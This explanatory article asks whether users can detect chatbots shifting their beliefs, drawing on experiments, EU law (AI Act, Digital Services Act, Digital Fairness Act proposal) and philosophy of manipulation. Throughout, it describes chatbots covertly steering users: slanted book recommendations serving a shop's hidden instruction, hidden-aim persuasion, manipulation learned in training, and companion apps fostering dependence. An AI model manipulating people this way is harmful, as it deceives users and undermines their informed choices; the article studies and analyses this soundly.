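# Can users detect when a chatbot is shifting their beliefs?

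## What there is to notice when a chatbot changes a mind

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn to produce replies from very large amounts of text. People use them to compare products, ask about politics and get advice on their lives, and these conversations can change what they believe or choose. Whether people notice this matters because unnoticed influence is hard to resist, and because many people see it as a sign of manipulation.

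Suppose a woman asks an online shop's chatbot to recommend a novel, saying she likes family sagas and nothing too grim. The chatbot offers five titles, one of which is among the books the shop has told it to favour. It describes that book in a warm paragraph that picks up her remark about family sagas. The other four each get a flat line or praise with a caveat. She picks the favoured book and is happy with it, without knowing about the shop's instruction. For an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built a shop much like this one, using a catalogue of real e-books and choosing the favoured titles at random.

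### The speaker, the slant, the technique and the effect

She could have noticed several things, one of which is that she was talking to an AI. In this shop she already knows that, and it helps her very little, since honest and slanted chatbots are both AIs.

A user might also notice that the advice leans one way. A slant is a property of the text, such as one book getting better treatment than the rest. An aim is a possible reason for the slant, and it is hidden when someone gives the model a goal, such as promoting a product or a policy, without the user knowing. The shopper might see the slant without suspecting an aim, because she would also expect a glowing description of the book that suits her best. Or she might suspect an aim simply because shops try to sell things, but fail to spot which book it favours. A slant can also arise without anyone intending it, in which case there is no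 sponsor for the user to find. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model could learn manipulative habits by imitating human writing that contains them, or because training rewarded it for clicks and approval.

A user might also notice the technique. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), the standard account in consumer research of what people know about those who try to persuade them, covers both the persuader's goals and the persuader's tactics. In the bookshop, the tactics are the personal touch in one description and the dullness of the other four. The dullness is probably harder to catch, because a short, lukewarm description doesn't look like a sales pitch. Spotting a technique doesn't settle whether there is an aim behind it, because models also use persuasive techniques when nobody has told them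 to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) audits such techniques, including logical and emotional appeals, in everyday conversations.

Last, she might notice that the chatbot has changed her view or choice. She would not find this by reading the transcript more closely, because it is a fact about her.

Two terms keep these apart. *Awareness of the attempt* means knowing that the system is trying to steer, or that its output is slanted. *Awareness of the effect* means knowing that one's own belief or choice has changed because of the system. Psychologists drew similar distinctions long before chatbots. Chartrand (2005), in *The Role of Conscious Awareness in Consumer Behavior*, separated awareness of the environmental feature that triggers an automatic mental process, awareness of the process, and awareness of its outcome, and asked researchers to specify which of them people lack. The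 shopper read every word of the warm paragraph, so she was aware of the feature. If she missed anything, it was how the paragraph affected her. Hidden influence in a chat differs from the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which an image flashes by too fast to see, because the whole message is on the screen.

### How one kind of awareness can go without another

A more suspicious shopper might notice that the chatbot is pushing one of the five books and still miss how this affects her choice. She discounts the praise and compares the books on what she takes to be their merits, but her idea of the other four comes from the chatbot's flat descriptions. Because she hasn't corrected for those, she may buy the favoured book, sure that she resisted the chatbot's influence.

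A user can also notice that a belief has changed but misjudge the cause. In the experiment behind *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants discussed everyday questions with a chatbot that had a hidden aim in only some conditions. One question was whether companies can be trusted with a person's data, and the belief at issue was that companies generally act in their users' interests. After talking to a chatbot with a hidden aim, a man might notice that he trusts companies more and credit the evidence. He would be partly right, since the chatbot may well have given him true facts about data protection, but he wouldn't know that the chatbot chose those facts to serve someone else's goal.

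A person can also know that chatbots steer users and still be unable to tell when a particular reply is doing it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which concerns chatbots that adapt their arguments to signals from the user's body, points out that a disclosure may draw attention to this tactic without revealing when or how it shaped a given answer. It also argues that disclosure may change how people see a message and its source without changing how they respond to the argument, so someone can trust a chatbot less and still be persuaded by it.

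People can also suspect a slant in advice that has none. Any measure of whether users notice a slant has to account for these false alarms, because a user who distrusts every chatbot will be right about the slanted ones without having detected anything.

### How researchers establish that beliefs have moved

Researchers need to know that an effect occurred before they can ask whether people noticed it. The shopper's choice of a favoured book doesn't prove that the chatbot influenced her, because she might have chosen it anyway. Comparing her views before and after the conversation gives better evidence, but it is still weak. Carroll and colleagues warn against treating a person's starting point as the baseline, because people change without being manipulated, and many of those changes are good. A person who spends ten minutes thinking about data privacy may shift a little whatever the chatbot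 writes.

Researchers therefore randomly assign people either to talk to a persuasive chatbot or to join a comparison group. If people chose for themselves, those who picked the chatbot might be more curious or more undecided than the rest, and that could account for any later difference in belief. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so the comparison group shows roughly where the other group would have ended up without the steering. In this field, the *belief shift* is the average difference in stated belief or attitude between people exposed to an influence and a comparison group.

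In an invented example, a thousand people rate their agreement with the statement about companies on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average is 40. Half of them, picked at random, then talk to a chatbot with a hidden aim, and the other half talk to the same chatbot without one. When everyone rates the statement again, the first group averages 49 and the second group 43, so the belief shift is 6 points. A researcher who looked only at the first group would report a shift of 9 points, overstating the effect by half.

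The rating beforehand is optional, since random assignment already makes the groups comparable. It helps because people start with very different views, and subtracting each person's first rating removes much of that variation. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* compared such designs and recommends asking twice. It reports little or no bias from the repeated question, even though people might stick to their first answer to stay consistent.

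A shift of six points on a 100-point scale is hard to compare with a shift of half a point on a five-point scale, so researchers convert both into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of answers in the sample. If the spread in the invented example is 24 points, a shift of 6 points is 0.25 SD. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured attitudes to universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, on a five-point scale. One SD in that study was about 1.4 points, so 0.25 SD would be roughly a third of a point. A weakness of this unit is that it depends on who is in the sample. When people already agree, the spread is small, so the same shift in points is a larger number of SDs.

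What the comparison group does matters as much as having one. Holland (1986) argues in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, a classic paper on the logic of experiments, that a cause has an effect only relative to some other condition. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, randomly assigned three quarters of their participants to discuss a policy topic with a chatbot and the rest to chat with it about travel. Half of the topics concerned chatbots themselves, and simply using one might have changed people's views on those, so it helps that the travel group used one too. This design measures the effect of discussing a policy with an ordinary chatbot, whereas *The Hidden Puppet Master* isolates the effect of adding a hidden aim to a conversation. Both effects are belief shifts, but only the second is direct evidence about covert steering. In the bookshop example,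 one could compare the slanted chatbot with a neutral chatbot, a plain search page, or no help at all, and get three different answers about how much it influenced the shopper.

### Why no one can observe their own shift

All of these numbers describe groups. Write Y(1) for what one particular person believes after the steered conversation, and Y(0) for what the same person would have believed at the same moment after a neutral one. The effect on that person is

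Y(1) − Y(0).

Only one of the two conversations takes place, so only one of the two values can be observed. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, and his example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can observe her score at the end of the year, but never the score she would have had after a year of the standard programme. An experiment avoids the problem by estimating an average effect instead of an individual one, using the average of Y(1) in one group minus the average of Y(0) in another.

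But very different individual changes can produce the same average. A shift of 6 points could mean that everyone moved by 6, or that one person in ten moved by 60 and the others didn't move. Some people may have moved away from the chatbot's position while others moved further towards it. Some people in the steered group may also not have encountered any steering. Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to argue against each participant's existing position on basic income, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. A participant whose conversation never came near the subject would be correct to report noticing nothing.

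People do form views, often sensible ones, about what has influenced them. Holland describes the everyday method, which is to assume that things would have stayed as they were and attribute any difference to whatever has just happened. This works well for a light switch, and tolerably for someone who loses an opinion held firmly for years during an hour's conversation. It hardly works for the shopper, because she arrived with no title in mind and has no earlier choice to compare with.

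Memory and question wording add to the difficulty. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, cite evidence that people remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. They also show that people asked how their attitude has changed often report their current attitude instead. In 2017 a pollster asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Senate candidate, made them more or less likely to support him, and some said more likely. Graham and Coppock interpret this answer as meaning that those voters supported him anyway. A survey can instead ask people what they would have thought without the information, but their answers are still guesses. They measure what people believe the effect was, which may differ from the actual effect.

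A more basic reason for caution when people fail to mention an influence is that nobody can list everything that went into a decision. Stafford (2014), in *The perspectival shift*, argues that experiments isolate one small cause from a background of individual differences, then treat people as ignorant of their own minds when they do not name it. If the shopper says she chose the book because it is a family saga and not too grim, that may be most of the truth, even if the warm paragraph tipped the balance. She may have left out the paragraph because she lacks insight, or only because it was a minor factor.

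An experimenter knows whether a given chatbot had a hidden aim, and can therefore mark each participant's answer about it right or wrong. But when Hewitt and colleagues asked participants whether talking to the chatbot had changed their views, no one could check any individual reply. Researchers can still detect errors across a group. If the steered half moved by 6 points relative to the comparison group and every member denies being influenced, some of them are mistaken, though nobody can tell which.

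### Two questions about noticing

People may suspect a slant where there is none or miss a real one, and they cannot directly observe how a conversation affected them. This raises the question of whether researchers can measure noticing at all.

The other question is whether noticing marks the line between acceptable and manipulative influence. Under some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, what is forbidden depends partly on a person's awareness, and much of the research literature includes awareness in its definitions of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. They care about this because people cannot consent to an influence they don't know about,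 and may fail to resist it. But their definition concerns awareness of the attempt, not awareness of any resulting change. If a reader learns the details of a complicated policy from a chatbot and her opinion drifts as a result without her noticing, it is not obvious that anyone has wronged her. The suspicious shopper did notice the attempt, but the shop's instruction may still have influenced her.

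## What manipulation laws say about awareness

A shopper may see through a chatbot's sales pitch and still buy the book it favours. A law that forbids only influence people fail to notice would not cover this case, but a law that forbids influence that distorts decisions might. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which bans some manipulative AI systems outright, has elements of both.

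The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. The main official interpretation is the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), dated two days later. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, wrote the guidelines for the authorities that enforce the ban and the companies that must comply with it. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

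### What the ban requires

The Commission divides the Article into four conditions, all of which must hold. First, someone must put the AI system on the EU market, put it into service or use it. Second, the system must deploy a prohibited kind of technique. Third, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, meaning it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to one they would not otherwise have made. Fourth, that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. A plausible causal link must connect the technique to the distortion and the distortion to the harm.

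The Article lists three kinds of technique, and any one of them is enough to meet this part of the test. Subliminal techniques work "beyond a person's consciousness". The Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed to influence or control behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or a difficult situation. One of its examples is background sound that makes people anxious. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, such as a chatbot using a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative.

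The wording refers to a lack of awareness only for the subliminal kind. Deception fails if the victim knows that the information is false, but it can succeed even if she knows that someone is trying to persuade her. For the other two kinds, therefore, an authority would not have to show that the target failed to notice the attempt.

The Commission does not read the word "purposefully" as requiring that somebody meant to manipulate. A system that learned manipulative behavior from its training data can also fall under the ban, and the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on this point. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the supplier has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

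The ban would almost certainly not cover the bookshop, because buying a novel she enjoys does a customer no significant harm. The main types of harm in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic. The Commission judges whether a harm is significant by how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Bruises and passing discomfort do not normally count. If the shop sold expensive loans instead of novels, and its chatbot steered people with little money towards the worst of them, the same slant might well meet the significant-harm condition.

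This condition also means that influence can be legal even if users never notice it. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Its users may suffer some stress and physical discomfort while they quit, but the health benefit outweighs this, so the ban does not apply.

The guidelines include the forming of opinions and beliefs among the things that a technique can impair, but the Article also requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. A belief shift therefore seems to count only once it leads to such a decision. For example, if someone talks to a chatbot with a hidden aim and comes away trusting companies more with his data, that may not count until he acts on it, such as by handing over the data. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised a draft of the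 law because a system could alter what people like or want now and affect their behaviour only much later. They proposed that the ban cover preferences as well, but the final text still refers to behaviour.

### Two readings of "subliminal"

The Act does not define "subliminal". Franklin and colleagues discuss two definitions by Bermúdez and colleagues. Under the narrow definition, a technique is subliminal if it influences people through a stimulus they don't know they have received. Under the broad one, a technique is subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how the influence works, or of its effect on their decisions, values or beliefs.

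Ordinary chat text fits the narrow definition of subliminal techniques poorly because the user reads all of it. A chatbot could use such techniques only by adding something to the text. The Commission gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that flashes brief visual cues and plays sounds too faint to hear.

Many kinds of chat could meet the broad definition, because it is enough for the user to be unaware of the attempt, how it works, or its effect. A shopper who doesn't know that the bookshop favours certain titles is unaware of the attempt. One who suspects a favourite, but doesn't realise that the flat descriptions of the other four books are part of the pitch, is unaware of how the attempt works. One who has spotted the whole scheme but wrongly believes that she resisted it is unaware of its effect.

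The last possibility makes the definition very broad. Nobody can observe how a conversation has changed their own views, so people are likely to be at least partly unaware of the effect of almost any successful argument, including an honest one. The definition alone therefore cannot separate good influence from bad. Franklin and colleagues treat it as a first step. They would next ask whether the technique significantly reduces people's capacity to act on their own values, and then whether it raises the risk of harm. The Act's conditions on distortion and harm serve a similar purpose.

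EU texts give some support to both the narrow and the broad reading. EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the purpose of the rules but are not binding. The European Commission's online text of *Recital 29* describes subliminal components as audio, image and video stimuli that people cannot perceive, which is the narrow reading. Paragraph 65 of the Commission's guidelines is much closer to the broad reading. It describes influence where the person is unaware of the influence itself, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions and on how they form values and opinions.

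Most of the examples that follow are nonetheless old-fashioned: images that flash by too fast to register, sounds masked by other sounds, and faint physical sensations. Two go further, covering changes to people's sense of time and misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another. The bookshop's chatbot does something similar to misdirection when it describes one book vividly and four books dully. A court that followed the recital closely could still decide that this is not subliminal, because the user can see every word.

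The choice between the two readings may matter little for a chatbot with a deliberate hidden aim, since the same conduct could count as purposefully manipulative. It matters more when nobody intended the slant. Suppose a chatbot learned in training to flatter users into bad financial decisions, even though the supplier took reasonable precautions. The supplier might argue that the manipulation was incidental and so not purposeful. But the word "purposefully" does not apply to subliminal techniques, so the ban could still cover the chatbot if "subliminal" is read broadly.

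### Techniques that people notice and cannot resist

A manipulative technique can fall under the ban even if the user notices it. Recital 29 covers techniques that people are not consciously aware of, and also those they are aware of but "can still be deceived or are not able to control or resist them". The Commission repeats this for both manipulative and deceptive techniques. So if a lender's chatbot pressed customers into ruinous loans, the lender could not defend itself just by showing that the customers had recognised the sales pitch.

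Companion chatbots are a more natural case than shops. The Commission describes an app that imitates human speech and emotion, makes its users emotionally dependent, and encourages something like addiction, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. The example applies whether or not users see what the app is doing. A lonely person may understand that the app plays on her loneliness and still keep talking to it every night.

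Neither text includes a test for distinguishing someone who could not resist from someone who chose not to. A customer who recognises a pitch and buys anyway may have given in to it or found it convincing after thinking it over, and an observer can't tell which. Experiments that warn only some users about a technique can help, because if the warned users' beliefs shift as much as everyone else's, knowing about the technique has given them little control over it.

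The same doubt applies to labels. Article 50 of the Act requires suppliers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, and it requires labels on deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. The Commission says such labels reduce the risk of deception, and so of harmful distortion. But it adds in a footnote that a labelled chatbot or deepfake may still significantly affect people, and may then fall under the ban if the other conditions hold.

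In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) examines chatbots that offer something like therapy. Krook argues that the Act's transparency rules do little about harm that builds up over weeks or months of seemingly insignificant conversations, and that such harm can occur even when users know they are talking to an AI. Recital 29 mentions harms that accumulate over time, and Krook acknowledges that the Act covers them but doubts that it will prevent them. Each reply in such a case may look harmless, so an authority would have to trace the damage to the pattern as a whole.

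### How awareness comes back in

Awareness doesn't decide the matter under two of the three headings, but it is part of the condition about informed decisions. According to the Commission, a person making an informed decision needs to understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour. Franklin and colleagues had proposed something similar, in which an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, the absence of manipulation and an understanding of the AI's influence.

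A strict requirement to know how a system has affected one's behaviour would be impossible to meet. The requirement is manageable because the Commission included the word "possible". A shopper can know that the chatbot may be promoting certain books, and that this could sway her, without knowing whether it did. That is closer to awareness of the attempt than of the effect, and a shop could provide it by being open about the chatbot's instructions.

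The Commission also relies mainly on openness to distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which the Act does not prohibit. It writes that manipulation uses covert techniques "in most cases" and leads people to decisions they might not have made had they been fully aware of the influences on them. Manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense. A persuasive system may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it explains its objectives and how it works, gives accurate and relevant information, and helps people to weigh it. For example, a company is persuading if it openly uses software that reads customers' emotions to give them better support, but manipulating if it secretly uses such software to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to pay.

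The Commission also considers consent. In one of its examples, a system uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster. The learners don't perceive the stimuli, but the Commission does not consider the system manipulative if it operates transparently and they freely choose to use it. The example shows that the Commission focuses on whether people know about the attempt to influence them, even if they don't perceive the stimuli. The bookshop's customers, by contrast, see everything on the screen but don't know about the instruction behind it.

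This passage is in some tension with the recital. In the account of persuasion, a lack of awareness is what takes away a person's freedom to choose, and elsewhere the Commission calls the "primarily covert nature of the influence" a key element of the ban. Read alone, those pages might suggest that open attempts at manipulation are always lawful, which the recital contradicts. The texts are easiest to reconcile if secrecy is a typical sign of manipulation but not a condition of it. Franklin and colleagues similarly call covertness a good proxy but warn against relying on it, since a person can know she is being guilt-tripped and still be manipulated.

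The description of lawful persuasion also sets a high standard. Few chatbots or human salespeople explain their objectives while making a recommendation. But falling short of the standard does not by itself make a system illegal. Recital 29 protects common commercial practices such as advertising, as long as they comply with other laws, and the ban applies only when all four conditions hold. A chatbot with a hidden aim fails the Commission's description of lawful persuasion almost by definition, but it may still be lawful under the Act if it does no serious harm.

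### What a detection rate could prove

Even if researchers found that nine in ten users of the lender's chatbot fail to notice that it favours the worst loans, that would not settle the legal question.

In its AI Act guidelines, the Commission bases its interpretation of "material distortion" on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's general law on how traders treat consumers. Authorities applying that directive judge a practice by its likely impact on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, allowing for social, cultural and linguistic factors. For the AI Act, the Commission adapts this standard to the average individual in the group that a system affects. According to the guidelines, an authority does not have to prove that some percentage of people were misled by a practice, and courts use their own judgement about how a typical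 consumer would react.

The law therefore sets no threshold detection rate. An authority could find against the lender even if half its customers had noticed the slant, or clear it even if hardly any had. The standard is partly about how people ought to behave, so a court might decide that a reasonably observant customer would have caught something that hurried customers missed. The Court of Justice made this argument harder to win in *Compass Banca*, a 2024 judgment that the Commission cites, by holding that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair even the average consumer's decisions. An experiment in which careful, motivated people overlook a slant would help to show that the technique is at fault rather than the customers.

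A detection rate also doesn't show whether a chatbot distorted people's decisions, which is what the condition concerns. People may notice a slant and still follow it, or miss it and ignore the advice. A randomised comparison of people's choices with the slanted chatbot and with a neutral one would be better evidence, because the law concerns decisions that people "would not have otherwise taken". The effects need not have occurred already. The Commission asks for sufficient indication that they are likely, based on scientific knowledge and methods and on what is known about the system's impact in real life.

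Authorities look at the average individual, so they do not need to determine what one particular customer would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe. But large changes in a few people can produce an average effect, so an experiment might find a clear effect even if the typical customer was unaffected.

Under the guidelines, authorities may instead take the viewpoint of specific individuals where manipulation is highly personalised or particularly harms a vulnerable group. A chatbot that composes every reply for one reader is an obvious candidate for this approach. The approach again requires the unobservable comparison, though the Commission partly eases the problem by asking whether the system is capable of undermining that person's autonomy, in addition to asking about actual or likely harm.

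*Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends redefining the "average consumer" benchmark to reflect how anyone can be vulnerable online. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, gives the reasoning: vulnerability depends on the situation, and financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how a person responds to commercial pressure. Someone who would normally recognise a sales tactic may miss it in those circumstances.

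### Advertising, platforms and shops

The Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which covers television and video services, has an older and simpler rule. As the Commission notes, it strictly prohibits subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising. The rule has no condition about harm, so an advertiser who hides an image between frames breaks it even if no viewer buys anything. The only test is whether people can perceive the message. The AI Act borrows the term "subliminal" but adds conditions about distortion and harm, and it lists subliminal techniques alongside two other kinds that people may notice.

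More recent EU laws address the problem by regulating dark patterns, designs that push users into choices they might not otherwise make. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It sets no separate condition about whether users notice. The rule has two large gaps. It excludes practices already covered by consumer or data protection law, and it applies only to online platforms, services such as marketplaces and social networks that store and publish what their users supply. It therefore doesn't apply to a shop that sells its own books through its own chatbot.

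The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would close much of this gap. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and keep the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices. Article 10(1), the new rule on dark patterns, would ban traders from building or running an interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or likely to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour, as quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rule would apply to every trader with an online interface, whatever its business model.

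Under that wording, the test is likely effect. A court could conceivably decide that influence must be hidden to count as manipulation, but the words about distorting behaviour "otherwise" would still cover visible pressure. The proposal also lists designs that would always be unlawful, and the Commission could add to the list later. Domínguez de Olazábal counts ten, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) mentions another, false claims that a product has almost sold out. Fake notifications and false claims work because people don't realise they are false, but repeated attempts to change a decision would be illegal even though people notice them.

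It is less clear how these rules would apply to what a chatbot writes. A misleading button is plainly part of an interface, but a warm paragraph about one book is content inside it, and a trader could argue that Article 10 covers the chat window and not the conversation. The general consumer rules may matter more here because they have no threshold of significant harm, and the Commission notes that under them even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. This fits a chatbot that steers people by choosing which true facts to mention. The proposal would also clarify that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A chatbot that manipulated people into staying in the conversation could then break the rules without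 selling them anything.

For features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and certain interactions with AI, the proposal relies more on users. Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves people to protect themselves against practices that companies deliberately design and test. The approach also assumes considerable awareness, because users must notice a feature's pull before they will look for the switch.

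The consumer rules would not cover a chatbot that covertly promotes a policy, because they concern economic behaviour. The AI Act's ban is not limited to economic behaviour, and it protects people as voters as well as consumers. But an authority would have to identify a decision that the chatbot distorted, such as a vote, and significant harm that the decision caused or was likely to cause. The Commission mentions harm to society mainly as something that can compound physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. The ban would therefore be difficult to apply to a campaign that slightly changed a million people's views on basic income without any of them noticing.

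## Whether manipulation has to be hidden

The European Commission treats secrecy as a common sign of manipulation but not a requirement. Many philosophers and AI researchers define manipulation as influence that its target doesn't notice. If that definition is right, studying whether users notice a chatbot's steering also largely tests whether it manipulates them. Otherwise, a chatbot could manipulate people who see exactly what it is doing.

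### The argument for hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the best-known defence of the definition in *Online Manipulation*. They start with two other kinds of influence, persuasion and coercion. Persuasion, in their narrow sense, means offering someone reasons or incentives and leaving the choice to her, while coercion means removing every acceptable option but one. A manager who wants her sales staff to work late can argue that long summer evenings bring in more customers, offer overtime pay, or threaten to sack anyone who goes home. In each case, the staff understand what is happening and make the decision themselves, even if the threat leaves them little choice.

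Manipulation, on their view, takes part of the decision away from the person making it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Manipulation interferes with how people decide, so that they are no longer the authors of their decision.
2. Someone who is aware of an influence, and understands it, can take it into account when she decides.
3. Someone who can take an influence into account is still the author of her decision.
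4. So manipulation works only on people who are unaware of the influence or do not understand it.

Susser and colleagues give the example of a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one case, her friends keep putting the finest martinis in front of her until she has one. In the other, different friends who know she worries about her weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides to stay sober. Susser and colleagues count only the second case as manipulation, even though she agrees that staying sober is the better decision. In the first case she knew what her friends were doing and could prepare to resist, whereas in the second she would later find out that she had been acting on someone else's plan.

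The view that manipulation must be hidden explains why people who discover a hidden influence feel like puppets, even if nobody lied to them and the outcome was good. It also explains how a chatbot could manipulate by choosing which true facts to mention. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the view but credits it with solving a puzzle about where manipulation ends and coercion begins. If a person sees an influence and goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what was wrong with it, but if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. An influence she doesn't see could be wrong without being coercive.

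Research on AI has largely adopted this view. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by language models, defines manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) makes the related claim that deception and a lack of transparency always bypass rational decision-making.

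### Manipulation in plain sight

Critics reply that people often manipulate each other openly. Klenk quotes a case by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice can see that her father wants her to stay at home and is using her guilt to get his way, so nothing is hidden from her. In a case by Moti Gorin, an employee openly tempts a recovering alcoholic at work to start drinking again so that the colleague will lose a promotion.

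Susser and colleagues answer that these are not cases of manipulation. If Janice could not resist the guilt, her father coerced her. If she could have resisted, she acted on a bad reason, but the decision was still hers.

This answer works better for a single temptation than for sustained pressure. Janice could have gone to New York, so it seems wrong to say that her father coerced her. But describing her only as someone who acted on a bad reason leaves out that he kept appealing to her guilt because he expected it to succeed. Similarly, a parent who gives in to a child's fortieth request for a phone has usually learned no new reason to buy one since the first. Resistance comes in degrees, and an influence can wear it down without making it impossible. The lonely user who knows that a companion app plays on her loneliness, and still talks to it every night, seems to be in this position.

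Some who think manipulation must be hidden have argued that manipulators hide the intention behind their influence, rather than the influence itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes two such proposals. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield that they use methods that make their intentions deniable. These proposals help explain a false friend like Iago in *Othello*, but not nagging, because a child who nags for a phone makes no secret of wanting it.

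A defender of the hidden-influence view could also accept that guilt trips are wrong but call them something other than manipulation. The dispute would then be partly verbal, but Klenk argues that the choice of definition has practical effects. On the hidden-influence view, a salesman who appeals to a customer's pride has not manipulated her if she sees through it, so whether manipulation took place depends on how alert or lucky she was. Klenk worries that this makes preventing manipulation partly the victim's job, and that governments would rather educate the public than restrain manipulators.

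Susser and colleagues have a better answer to this objection than Klenk allows. They agree that manipulation is a "success concept", meaning that it has occurred only if it affected someone. But they also define *manipulative practices*, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman engaged in a manipulative practice whether or not this customer caught him. Likewise, a shop cannot excuse its chatbot by pointing to the customers who noticed the slant. A detection rate is therefore evidence of how many users the chatbot manipulated, but much weaker evidence of whether the shop behaved acceptably.

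### Influence that nobody notices and nobody minds

The definition may also cover too much. A well-designed page guides readers to the important information first, and few of them notice. A teacher picks examples that make a theory easy to grasp, and her students remember the theory without thinking about how she picked them. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and customers tend to take it. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that many ordinary decisions come from unconscious mental processes, and that these often seem perfectly legitimate.

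Susser and colleagues can exclude most of these cases because they define "hidden" more narrowly than "unnoticed". For them, an influence is hidden if somebody intended to hide it and it either escapes the person's awareness or undermines the assumptions she normally relies on. They developed the point in response to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who doubted that anyone could spell out what must be disclosed. He asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think not, because people can guess roughly why the warnings are there. But they think the public would be right to feel manipulated if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers.

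This gives sensible results for both the teacher and the bookshop. The teacher's students don't know why she chose each example, but they correctly assume that she wants them to understand. A bookshop customer can assume that the shop wants to sell her something, but when she asks for a family saga, she would not normally assume that the shop has already decided which one to praise.

A drawback of this account is that whether a slant counts as hidden depends on more than what is going on in the customer's mind. It also depends on what she was entitled to assume, which depends partly on social norms, and these can change. If every shop's chatbot favoured certain titles and everyone knew it, the same reply might stop counting as hidden even though customers still could not tell which title the chatbot was pushing. Evidence that users missed a slant would therefore not be enough to show that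 it was hidden in this sense.

The friends who post articles about calories are still a hard case for the definition. They meet it, yet many people would call what they did tactful, or at worst a little sly. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation is sometimes justified, but they think it still does some harm to a person's authorship of her own life, which the benefits must outweigh.

### Accounts that do without secrecy

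Other philosophers look elsewhere for what is wrong with manipulation. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Robert Noggle's account as the most significant of the recent efforts. Noggle starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions can each go wrong in their own way. A belief goes wrong if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention goes wrong if it settles on something that matters little to the choice. In his 1996 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, manipulating someone means trying to make her mental states go wrong in these ways.

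Lying is then just one kind of manipulation, and manipulators often use secrecy. The bookshop's chatbot could count as manipulative even if every sentence it wrote was accurate, because the warm paragraph and the four flat ones draw the shopper's attention away from differences she would care about.

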